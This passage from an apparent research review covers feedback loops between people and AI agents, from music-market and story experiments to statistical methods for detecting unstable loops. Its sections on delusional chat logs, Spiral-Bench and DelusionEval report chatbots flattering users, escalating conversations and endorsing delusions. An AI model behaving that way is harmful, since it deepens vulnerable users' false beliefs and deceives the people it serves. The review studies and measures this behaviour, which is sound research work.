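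People also decided how many songs to sample, about 3.7 on average, while the models always sampled four. When the researchers let the models sample 12 songs instead, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Under weak influence, people also saw the songs in a grid, while the models saw them in a list.

People strongly preferred songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, but most of the models chose almost evenly from the whole list. Some of people's apparent imitation under strong influence was therefore probably attention to position, so the real gap between people and models may be larger than a factor of four.

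Each group of agents also ran on a single model. A persona adds some variety, but thousands of copies of one model still differ less than thousands of people. Even in the independent worlds, the models' recommendations were more concentrated, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.446 versus 0.187 for people (zero means that all songs are equally popular). The experiment fairly represents what happens when a company deploys many copies of one model, but it cannot isolate how a single AI chooser differs from a single person. Hashemi and colleagues say that ruling out the effect of differences in design would require a matched experiment with people.

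### Agreement that is not imitation

Agents that react in the same way can look as if they are imitating each other in the naming game, in which pairs of players repeatedly choose a name from a list and try to match. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that, with five of the models it tested, the agents matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. Random choices would have matched one time in ten. The agents had the same default, so they agreed before there was anything to copy.

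Some groups of models are much easier to sway than groups of people, and others are harder. A minority that always promotes a rival name can overturn a group's naming convention once it is large enough. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) gives the necessary share as 25 per cent in experiments with people and from 2 to 67 per cent in groups of models, depending on the model. A group that is harder to sway is well protected against false claims from outside, but it is equally hard to correct when it is wrong.

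### Stories in mixed networks

If thousands of copies of one model drift together, people might reduce the drift by being different. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, tested this with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. Participants chose a story from a neighbour in a network, rewrote it and passed it on. In AI-only networks, the stories varied at first but became much more alike. Mixed networks had the most varied stories throughout. People in them also wrote more varied stories than people who saw only other people's work.

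An earlier version, *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (2025), shows in more detail how this happens. Each network was a grid of 25 places, and the stories passed through 25 rounds. Every network started with the same story, about a man called John who thinks he has lost his key while his cat plays with it indoors. GPT-4o was meant to fill half the places in the mixed network, but by the reported counts people wrote 254 of its 625 stories, or about 41 per cent.

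Shiiku and colleagues scored diversity by how little the stories' wording overlapped. The score fell by 0.034 in the AI-only network (95 per cent interval 0.021 to 0.047) and rose by 0.098 in the mixed one (0.064 to 0.131), which finished with the most varied stories. But averaged over all 25 rounds, the AI-only network was the most diverse, at 0.880, compared with 0.860 for the mixed network and 0.823 for people alone. The counts are exactly enough for one network of each kind, so the intervals cannot show how differently a second mixed network might have turned out, which is what parallel worlds are used to measure.

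People kept John, the cat and the keys in their texts until the end, while GPT-4o dropped them and drifted towards a few recurring themes, with words such as "cosmic" and "celestial". This suggests that mixing helped because people interrupted GPT-4o's drift towards those themes, while GPT-4o interrupted people's repetition of the same details.

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), people's stories were more varied than AI stories overall, but their diversity fell by 0.11 over two revisions, while that of the AI stories rose by 0.024. The different starting points probably explain why people's stories were more varied than AI stories here but less varied in the grid. These participants wrote their own stories from a prompt, whereas everyone in the grid began with John and his key.

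### A search with a right answer

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested mixed groups on a task with a correct answer. Players tried to guess a hidden word, and each guess received a score for how close it was in meaning. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round began with the best guess from the previous one. In mixed games, a person or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen at random, played each round, and people played about half the rounds.

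When only Gemini played, it stayed close to the hint in 99 per cent of rounds, even when the hint was poor. Only 37 per cent of its guesses within a game were different words, compared with 58 per cent in mixed games. The average best score was 65 for Gemini alone and 88 for mixed groups. Groups of people without AI did better than Gemini but worse than the mixed groups.

Most of the benefit came from improvement in the models' scores. Gemini scored much higher after seeing people's guesses than after seeing its own, while people's scores barely changed. People's guesses broke a loop in which the model kept searching around its own earlier guess. This is good evidence of damping, because the researchers assigned the rounds at random and ran 200 games.

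The benefit comes partly from variety itself. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the average best score to 73, a gain about a third as large as the gain from adding people. *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* also reports a partial benefit from combining GPT and Claude.

A score from outside the group, which Music Lab lacked, also damped the feedback in the word game, because popularity could not make a bad guess score well. Disputes about what a creditor intends, or whether a chatbot is conscious, have no outside score either.

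### Opinions in mixed networks

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) used a similar grid of 25 places to study how opinions spread on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. The first statements were split almost evenly between yes and no. In each of eight rounds, participants read their neighbours' statements, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and revised it to suit the group better. In the mixed network, 100 people supplied half the statements and xAI's Grok-4-Fast supplied the other half.

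Another model coded each statement as −1 (no), 0 (neutral or both) or 1 (yes), and the researchers measured polarisation as the variance of these numbers. Polarisation is 0 when a group is unanimous and 1 when it is split evenly between yes and no.

| Network | Runs | Final polarisation | Final correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok only | 21 | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.33 (0.13 to 0.51) |
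| Half people, half Grok | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The mixed network looks the calmest, but the repeated Grok runs varied too much for a single run to establish much. The table's interval for Grok is for an average of 21 runs, which implies that individual runs typically differed from that average by about 0.3. The gap between the mixed network and people alone is only 0.25, so if mixed networks vary as much as Grok-only ones, chance could easily have produced the whole difference. Gaubert and colleagues call the findings preliminary and plan more runs.

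Polarisation also depended on the instructions. Grok's final polarisation averaged 0.57 when it was told to give its own opinion and 0.36 when it was told to give the group's likely view.

Low polarisation can result from a cascade as well as from damping. A group can score close to zero because it finds common ground or because one side of the argument disappears, and a cascade would produce the second outcome. In the mixed network, all the statements that answered no disappeared.

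### One person among thirty agents

In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) studied how a platform filled with agents affects an individual. Each of the 122 participants spent ten minutes as the only person on an imitation of X, where 30 agents had been debating universal basic income. Half the participants saw a hostile debate and half saw a moderate one.

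On a five-point scale, participants rated the hostile debate as more emotional than the moderate one (3.58 against 2.44) and saw less uncertainty in it (2.07 against 2.90). Their own opinions did not change significantly. They wrote fewer comments in the hostile debate, an average of 0.28 each compared with 0.77 in the moderate one. Such withdrawal would calm a quarrel but also leave the thread to people who were still angry.

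The agents wrote everything before the person arrived, so that conditions would be the same for everyone. The feed adjusted to what the person clicked, but no agent could reply. The experiment therefore measured only the agents' influence on the person and cannot show whether a real exchange would have grown.

### When people damp a cascade and when they add to it

The popularity model gives a rough idea of how much people can dampen an early lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI models give popularity a weight of 0.9 and people give it 0.5. In a group that is half people, the average weight is 0.7, and a lead created by the first 30 participants shrinks to 39 per cent of its original size by the 720th, compared with 73 per cent in a group of AI models alone. But if people become more deferential in a group with AI models and their weight rises to 0.8, the lead shrinks only to 62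 per cent, so much of the damping is lost even though the group contains as many people as before.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) gives evidence that people do become more deferential to agents. When agents made up a large share of a group, the group converged strongly on more abstract and less informative expressions, and people's resistance to the agents' wording weakened. This happened through many small adjustments, each reasonable on its own, without any agent trying to persuade anyone. People in such groups can amplify a cascade, because each person who adopts the agents' wording makes it look more normal to the next.

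Labeling AI agents may increase the pressure to conform. The experiments with stories, hidden words and red meat did not tell people which contributions came from AI. Glickman and Sharot found that people changed their answers more often when they believed they disagreed with an AI. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review by Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), also notes that merely believing an associate is an AI can increase conformity. People on a platform that labels its agents might therefore do less to dampen the feedback than people did in the unlabeled experiments.

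Even a large group of people will offer less varied ideas if they all consult the same model before they speak. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. The ideas people had without help were all different, but 94 per cent of those produced with ChatGPT shared overlapping concepts, and nine participants independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

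Who is connected to whom also matters. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews decades of models in which connected groups reliably reach agreement, but what they agree on tends to be true only if influence is spread widely enough. Ten independent-minded people at the edge of a network may do less to stop a false claim than one in the middle. Youngblood and colleagues cite a coordination game in which even simple bots helped human groups out of dead ends by acting slightly at random, but only if the bots were in central positions and not too erratic.

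Nobody has directly measured the gain of a mixed cascade. Hashemi and colleagues suggest putting people and models in the same music worlds to test whether including a given share of people reduces divergence and restores self-correction.

### From short experiments to lasting settings

In Music Lab and the story and opinion grids, each person took part only once. The groups therefore kept receiving newcomers whom earlier rounds had not influenced, similar to the fresh human labels that limit bias in Taori and Hashimoto's retraining model. On a server that runs for months, the same people return after reading the agents' posts, and they may have picked up some of the tendencies they would need to resist. The experiments probably overstate the damping that people provide in this respect. They may understate it in other ways, because returning people can learn which agents are unreliable, check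 claims elsewhere, or leave.

Memory can determine whether a group reaches agreement. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, had groups of ten agents play 200 rounds of a naming game, using five different models. When agents could not see their past interactions, none of the 45 runs ended in agreement. When agents could see their last three or ten interactions, every group agreed on a name at some point, but more memory did not always help groups stay in agreement. With one mid-sized model, five of nine groups were in agreement at the end if agents saw three past interactions, but only one of nine if they saw ten. Experiments on agents without memory are therefore a poor guide to agents with memory files, and researchers can't assume that adding memory affects every model in the same way.

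The game of Go offers one of the few long records of people adapting to an AI. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals began to leave the standard openings earlier and more often. Youngblood and colleagues report that this disruption was modest and short-lived compared with four centuries of recorded games, although many observers had expected the standard openings to disappear. Openings had been growing more alike since the 1980s, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Researchers who started in 2016 and followed the game for only a few months would have mistaken a passing reaction for a permanent change, and could have blamed the AI for a trend that was already under way.

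## How to detect an unstable loop

When activity on a server rises, people and agents may be amplifying each other, an outside event may be driving both, or the trend may have started before the agents arrived, as it did in Go. Four questions help tell these cases apart. Is something growing? Does influence run both ways? Is the gain near or above one? Would breaking a link stop the growth? A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. For example, in the logs of delusional conversations, influence ran both ways, but the average estimates implied that disturbances die out.

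### Choosing and labelling a signal

An investigator first has to decide what might be growing. In a private chat where two parties take turns, every message gets one reply, so counting messages doesn't measure the gain. The share of messages that endorse a claim, or how certain the person sounds, would be a better signal. On a busy server, the number of replies per message is informative. It is best to choose the signal before looking at trends, because someone who checks twenty signals will probably find one that rose by chance.

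An average over a whole conversation can hide a trend within it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred a troubled simulated user to outside help about equally often over 20 turns. But ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased until near the end, so only ChatGPT-5 provided more damping as the conversation went on.

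Labelling errors can make the chart understate growth in delusional messages. If the error rates that Mehta and colleagues found in their sample hold for the whole dataset, their labeller missed a fifth of people's delusional messages and wrongly marked about 6 per cent of their ordinary ones as delusional. At those rates, if the true share of delusional messages doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, the labelled share would rise only from about 13 to 21 per cent.

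Errors that change over time are more dangerous because they can look like growth where there is none. This could happen if a company updates the labelling model halfway through, or if a human grader becomes stricter with practice. Some precautions are easy, such as using the same model version throughout, hiding the dates from graders, and relabelling a sample of old messages at the end.

Human graders are not a reliable standard either. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other assistant. This may be because GPT-5 graded more consistently, since an inconsistent grader agrees less with everyone.

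### Testing whether influence runs both ways

A Granger test, which comes from economics, asks whether one side's past improves predictions of the other side's future. Let h be the person's signal and m the agent's. The analyst fits two equations to the record and compares their errors:

h' = k + a·h

h' = k + a·h + b·m

The agent "Granger-causes" the person if the past values of both predict the person's next value better than the person's past values alone, by more than chance would explain. The analyst then swaps the two to test whether the person Granger-causes the agent. Practical tests usually include several past rounds, but with one round the equations used in the test are those of the linear model plus a constant, so the fitted coefficients also give an estimate of the gain.

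The test assumes that the relationship stays the same throughout the record, that the time steps suit the speed of the exchange, and that no outside cause reaches the two sides at different times. The last assumption is a particular problem with agents because they respond so fast. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found that among Moltbook comments that received a reply, half got the first one within 4.6 seconds. If news breaks at noon and agents post about it within seconds but people take up to an hour, the agents' posts will predict the people's posts even if nobody has read anyone else's. An analyst who knows about the news can add it to both equations. Otherwise, the agents will appear to be leading the people.

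A Granger test can also miss real influence. If a moderator's replies exactly offset every flare-up in a channel, the mood stays level and the moderator's past messages don't help predict it, even though the channel would be much angrier without them. Mehta and colleagues describe prediction over time as necessary for causal influence, but effective damping is an exception.

Testing every pair in a large group for influence can produce many false positives. Twenty participants form 380 directed pairs, so a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would find about 19 links even if nobody influenced anybody.

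### Counting how many events each event triggers

Influence in both directions is compatible with any gain, so the third question needs a different tool. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, explain a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

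where the sum runs over all earlier events. The background rate μ covers events with an outside cause, such as a post about the news. The function φ describes how much one event raises the rate and how quickly the effect fades. The total area under φ is r, the average number of further events that each event triggers directly.

One outside event triggers r others on average, those trigger r² more, and so on. If r is below one, the total is

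1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

A ratio r of 0.5 gives 2 events in all, and 0.9 gives 10. If r is 1 or more, the total number of events has no limit.

In a mixed group, r becomes four numbers, because people and agents can each trigger messages from either side. Suppose each message triggers 0.3 more from the sender's own side, each person's message triggers 0.8 from agents, and each agent's message triggers 0.7 from people. The gain is 0.3 + √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 1.05. Someone who counted only people's replies to people would find a ratio of 0.3 and wrongly conclude that the server was very stable.

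An analyst can measure the ratio directly if the platform records which message each reply answers. Eziz did this for 34,730 Moltbook threads. Posts drew an average of 5.57 direct replies, those replies drew 0.153 each, and the next level drew 0.008. Eziz predicted 6.6 comments per thread from the first figure and a ratio of 0.154, which he estimated from how rare deep threads were. The observed average was close, at 6.43. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the replies at each level have to add up to the total anyway (5.57 + 0.85 + 0.01 = 6.43).

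The low ratios themselves are more convincing, although Eziz points out that they could reflect how Moltbook ranked threads or limited posting. Reply links also miss some kinds of influence, such as an agent that reads a claim in one thread and repeats it in another.

### When a fitted ratio misleads

Without reply links, the model has to infer which events triggered which, and a changing background can make unrelated events look as if they triggered each other. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) describes a test on artificial financial data in which no event triggered any other, yet the fitted ratio stayed near one for almost all of a 14-year period. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024), which studies human viewers, warns against assuming a constant background for the same reason.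 On a mixed server, the background changes whenever people go to bed or a timer activates a group of agents.

A model can also make the opposite error and miss a brief unstable episode. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated records in which r was 0.65 except during a burst, when it was 1.35. The burst lasted eight times as long as the typical delay between an event and the events it triggers. A model that held r constant gave a median estimate of 0.96, so the system looked stable throughout. A model that let r change found the burst in 78 per cent of the records.

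Sornette then allowed the model to fit either a burst of triggering or a surge from outside. This lowered the detection rate to 71 per cent, but it also lowered false detections during a fivefold outside surge from 2.5 to 0.5 per cent. The method depends on a good estimate of the typical delay. Setting the delay to twice its true value raised false detections during an outside surge from 4 to 34 per cent. Since agents may reply in seconds and people the next day, a model of a server with both would probably need a separate delay for each.

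The amount of data needed to detect an unstable loop depends mostly on how far r is above one. Sornette's formulas give the number of events an episode must contain for a 50% chance of detecting that r exceeds one, if the analyst already knows when the episode began and ended. An event counts in full only if its effects had time to appear in the record.

| True ratio during the episode | Events needed if the model infers what triggered what | Events needed if the log records it |
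|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | about 2,100 | about 1,100 |
| 1.10 | about 560 | about 300 |
| 1.20 | about 150 | about 80 |
| 1.35 | about 56 | about 30 |
| 1.50 | about 30 | about 16 |

A strongly unstable loop can be detected within a few dozen events, while a marginal one might take thousands. Detection needs roughly half as many events if the log links each message to its trigger.

Charts of total activity are slow to show that a loop has been broken. Sornette applied the method to the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. People who fell ill between 17 and 27 May infected an average of about 3.9 others, while those who fell ill from 28 May onwards infected almost nobody. New cases still rose until 1 June, because nearly two weeks passed between one patient's first symptoms and those of the people they infected. Confirming the improvement with the model required data up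 to 11 June. If people on a server take days to respond, posts could likewise keep increasing after someone has broken the loop, and a moderator might wrongly credit whatever happened just before they fell.

### Rising variance and autocorrelation

A system that is losing stability often recovers more slowly from small shocks, and this may be visible before anything grows. Let x be the distance of a signal from its usual level, say how hostile a channel is compared with its average, and suppose that

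x' = φ·x + a random shock.

In this equation φ is a single number, unlike the function in the Hawkes model, and it equals the loop gain if x captures the whole loop. If the shocks are independent with variance σ², the variance V of the signal has to satisfy V = φ²·V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − φ²).

The autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between one value and the next, is φ itself.

| φ | Variance, if σ² = 1 | Rounds for a shock to halve |
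|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 69 |

These signs warn only of a gradual loss of stability. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes this from tipping caused by a random shock or by conditions that change too fast. A stable person can adopt a lasting false belief after one severe shock, without first becoming slower to recover from smaller ones.

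Even a gradual loss of stability may come with little warning. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in complex systems the usual warning signs may appear only very close to the tipping point. In linked systems, according to *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), a warning may be possible for the first system to tip but not for the one it causes to tip. A quarrel that spreads from one server to another might therefore reach the second without warning.

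Variance can easily give a false alarm, because doubling the size of the shocks multiplies it by four, about as much as raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) notes that a one-off event can raise the variance and a quieter environment can lower it just before a system tips. The paper recommends checking that variance and autocorrelation change together.

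This check reduces false alarms but would miss some quarrels. An example is the linear model with a = 0.5 in which one party follows, the other pushes back equally hard, and both receive independent shocks of the same size. As the strength of their influence rises from 0.6 to 0.85, the gain rises from 0.78 to 0.99 and the variance increases 14-fold, but the autocorrelation of each party's state stays at exactly 0.5 because the disturbance swings back and forth instead of staying on one side.

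Psychiatry offers the closest evidence from people. *Anticipating transitions in mental health in at-risk youth* (Schreuder, Wigman and colleagues, 2021) used six months of daily questionnaires from 122 young people at increased risk. Autocorrelation gave a warning for 59 per cent of those whose mental health suddenly dropped. In *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, the standard deviation gave more warnings than autocorrelation, but more of them were false. A short conversation has far less data. With 20 observations, the standard error of an estimated φ of 0.5 is about 0.19, which is too large to detect a gradual rise.

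### Breaking a link on purpose

Experiments can rule out hidden causes, which observation alone rarely does. The simplest experiment is to pause an agent and watch how everyone else behaves. The agent's own exchanges will stop whether or not there was a loop, so their ending proves nothing, as with the mistaken shutdown on Discord.

Pausing the agent can identify an unstable loop, but it doesn't cure it. Suppose a person and an agent are both at 1 in the unstable pair from the linear model, where a = 0.5 and b = c = 0.6. If someone pauses the agent for three rounds, the person's state falls to 0.125 instead of growing to 1.33, which is strong evidence that the agent was driving the growth. But the agent's memory file doesn't fade during the pause, so the agent returns at 1. The pair's average state is then 0.56, and it climbs back to 1 in about six rounds.

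Owners tend to pause agents when an argument is at its worst, and such arguments often calm down anyway, so a pause can appear to have helped when it didn't. Pausing agents at random times avoids this bias, though it would be wrong to leave someone in danger for the sake of a comparison.

An investigator can also leave everyone active and hide a signal, such as the vote counts. If hiding the counts makes choices more varied, the counts were part of the loop. Hashemi and colleagues did this with language models. To check for chance, they split a group that never saw counts into random halves 1,000 times to find out how much two groups would differ without feedback. On a live platform, people who can see the counts may tell those who can't, so it would be safer to hide them from whole channels than from individuals.

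An investigator can run parallel copies of an agent, as in the proposed replay of the loan dispute. A single run of each version would prove little. Distinguishing an agent that repays a loan 50 per cent of the time from one that repays 80 per cent would take about 40 runs of each, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. People can't be copied, but randomly assigning different people to each version serves the same purpose.

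### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can use a real transcript to change one reply while keeping everything before it the same. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. At each message from the person, the model under test received the excerpt up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers scored the reply, discarded it, and continued from the original transcript.

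Another model judged the replies and agreed with human judges about 78 per cent of the time. It found delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 86.2 per cent of the original replies and 15.6 per cent of GPT-5.4's. But the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, so even the same model was likely to do better on a second attempt. When GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, was run again, 50.3 per cent of its new replies showed delusional behaviour. Comparing GPT-5.4's replies with these new ones is fairer, and still shows a large improvement.

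Longer histories made replies worse, which a test that uses only short conversations would miss. Another 100 messages of history raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for its earlier behaviour in the conversation. With 350 extra messages, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

The replays cover only the chatbot's half of the loop. The person wrote each message in answer to the original chatbot, so the transcript can't show how that person would have answered the new reply. Moore and colleagues add that the replays leave out system prompts and memory from other conversations, and may therefore understate the problem in real products.

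### Conversations with simulated users

Another way to test a chatbot over many turns is to have a second model play the user. Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, as The Decoder describes it, runs 30 conversations of 20 turns in which Kimi K2 plays an easily influenced "seeker". GPT-5 then grades each reply for behaviours such as pushback, flattery and reinforcing delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a similar test with 16 scenarios of 12 turns each.

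Kirgis and colleagues used 14 of Spiral-Bench's openings to compare ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. They tested each model in the ordinary chat interface and through the API, the connection programmers use. In the chat interface, research assistants copied every message across by hand. The audit covered 56 conversations and 1,120 chatbot replies.

In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions and bad advice) as ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 showed less. Most automated tests use the API, so they can overstate or understate how much harmful behaviour ordinary users encounter.

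The results also changed over time. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. In October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the endpoint had the same name. Different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in method could have contributed. But ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed between them, so an unannounced update to ChatGPT-5 is the more likely explanation.

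A simulated user responds to the chatbot, so these tests close the loop that replays leave open, but the tester decides how the user responds. For example, *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) quotes Spiral-Bench's description of its user as "open-minded, curious, and suggestible". In the linear model, the tester's instructions set b, the agent's influence on the person, so the test can measure how the chatbot behaves but not the gain with a real person. The results also depend on which simulated users the tester chooses. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users.

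Simulated users can also behave in ways that real people wouldn't. In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the user agreed to call a crisis line, then described riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital while apparently still typing. ChatGPT-5 responded positively throughout.

Twenty turns are also too few to reveal slow growth. With a gain of 1.02, a disturbance grows by about half in 20 turns, and disagreements among the graders could easily hide that growth. After 100 turns, the disturbance would be about seven times its original size. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats without memory to keep the conversations separate, so the audit also leaves out anything a chatbot carries over from one day to the next.

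### Records of prompts, sources and memory edits

Most of these methods work better when the log records what triggered each message. An agent may have posted because a timer fired, because another agent wrote to it, or because its owner privately told it to, and the public message looks the same in all three cases. Li tried to infer hidden prompting on Moltbook from the timing of posts, but timing is a poor substitute for a record of the prompts.

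Hidden prompting can make a stable loop look critical. In a steady exchange, the share of messages triggered by other messages equals r. Suppose an owner secretly prompts 30 of every 100 messages, and the other 70 are replies. Then r is 0.7, but an analyst who can't see the prompts might count all the messages as replies and estimate r at about one.

Investigators need a record of where each claim came from. For each entry in a memory file, the software could note whether the agent observed it, heard it from a particular person or agent, or inferred it from an older entry. An investigator could then check whether 40 posts that repeat a claim all derive from one misread email. The software has to keep each source label when entries are summarised, and it should change the label when an agent restates a suspicion as fact.

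It also helps to keep every version of a memory file, with the time of each edit and the messages the agent had just read. In the loan dispute, this record could show what the borrower read just before it rewrote its instruction about spam. It would also supply the saved states needed for parallel copies.

Records can have gaps. The Moltbook archive that Eziz used has no comments for a 41.7-hour period in which it has 38,166 posts. Eziz thinks the archive probably failed to collect the comments, but can't be sure without the platform's own logs. Judging by comments alone, the agents would seem to fall silent and then burst into activity. Across organisations, it may also be unclear which agent wrote a message. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the infrastructure that still needs work.

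### Which methods researchers have tried on people and AI together

Most of the methods come from fields that had nothing to do with AI agents.

| Method | Earlier uses | Use with people and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| Granger tests | Economics | A model based on the same logic, fitted to chatbot logs from 19 people |
| Hawkes models | Earthquakes, finance, epidemics, human social media | Only a related count of replies on Moltbook, where people's part was mostly hidden |
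| Variance and autocorrelation | Ecology, psychiatry | No known test |
| Hidden signals and parallel worlds | Human music markets | Separate tests on people and on models |
| Replay with one reply changed | Tests of language models | Real people's messages, but no new responses from them |
| Simulated users | Tests of chatbots | None, since a model plays the person |

The biggest gap is that nobody appears to have measured the gain on a server where several people and agents talk for weeks, though the chat-log estimates can be used to calculate it roughly for private conversations. A good first attempt might be to fit a Hawkes model with separate delays for people and agents, using logs that record every prompt, and then check the result by pausing the agents at random times. If the model estimates a gain of 1.1 but activity continues unchanged during the pauses, the estimate is wrong.

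### False alarms and privacy

Even if a detector works well in a study, most of its alarms can be false in use, because runaway loops are probably rare. Suppose, in an invented example, that 10 of 10,000 conversations are runaway cases. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest would flag 9 runaway cases and about 500 other conversations.

| | Runaway | Not runaway | Total |
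|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent for half of them to be correct. A second detector with the same accuracy would leave about 8 true alarms and 25 false ones, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. Two detectors that use the same faulty labels would often make the same mistakes.

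Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If the detector runs every day and its errors are independent from day to day, it will flag nearly four-fifths of harmless conversations at least once within a month.

The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm it would do if the alarm is false. Slowing an agent's replies for an hour might be acceptable even if most alarms are false, but suspending someone's account or contacting their family would not be. Mehta and colleagues state that their labelling method isn't suitable for diagnosis, population screening or automated enforcement. They also warn that similar methods could help someone find and exploit vulnerable users.

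The logs most useful for studying these loops are the hardest to share. Moore and colleagues kept the main excerpts in *DelusionEval* to 20 messages partly because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones, and they do not release the longer histories. Mehta and colleagues plan to release only yes-or-no labels, without the text or the times of the messages. Those labels are enough to repeat their analysis, which counts turns, but not to fit a Hawkes model in real time, which requires each message's arrival time.
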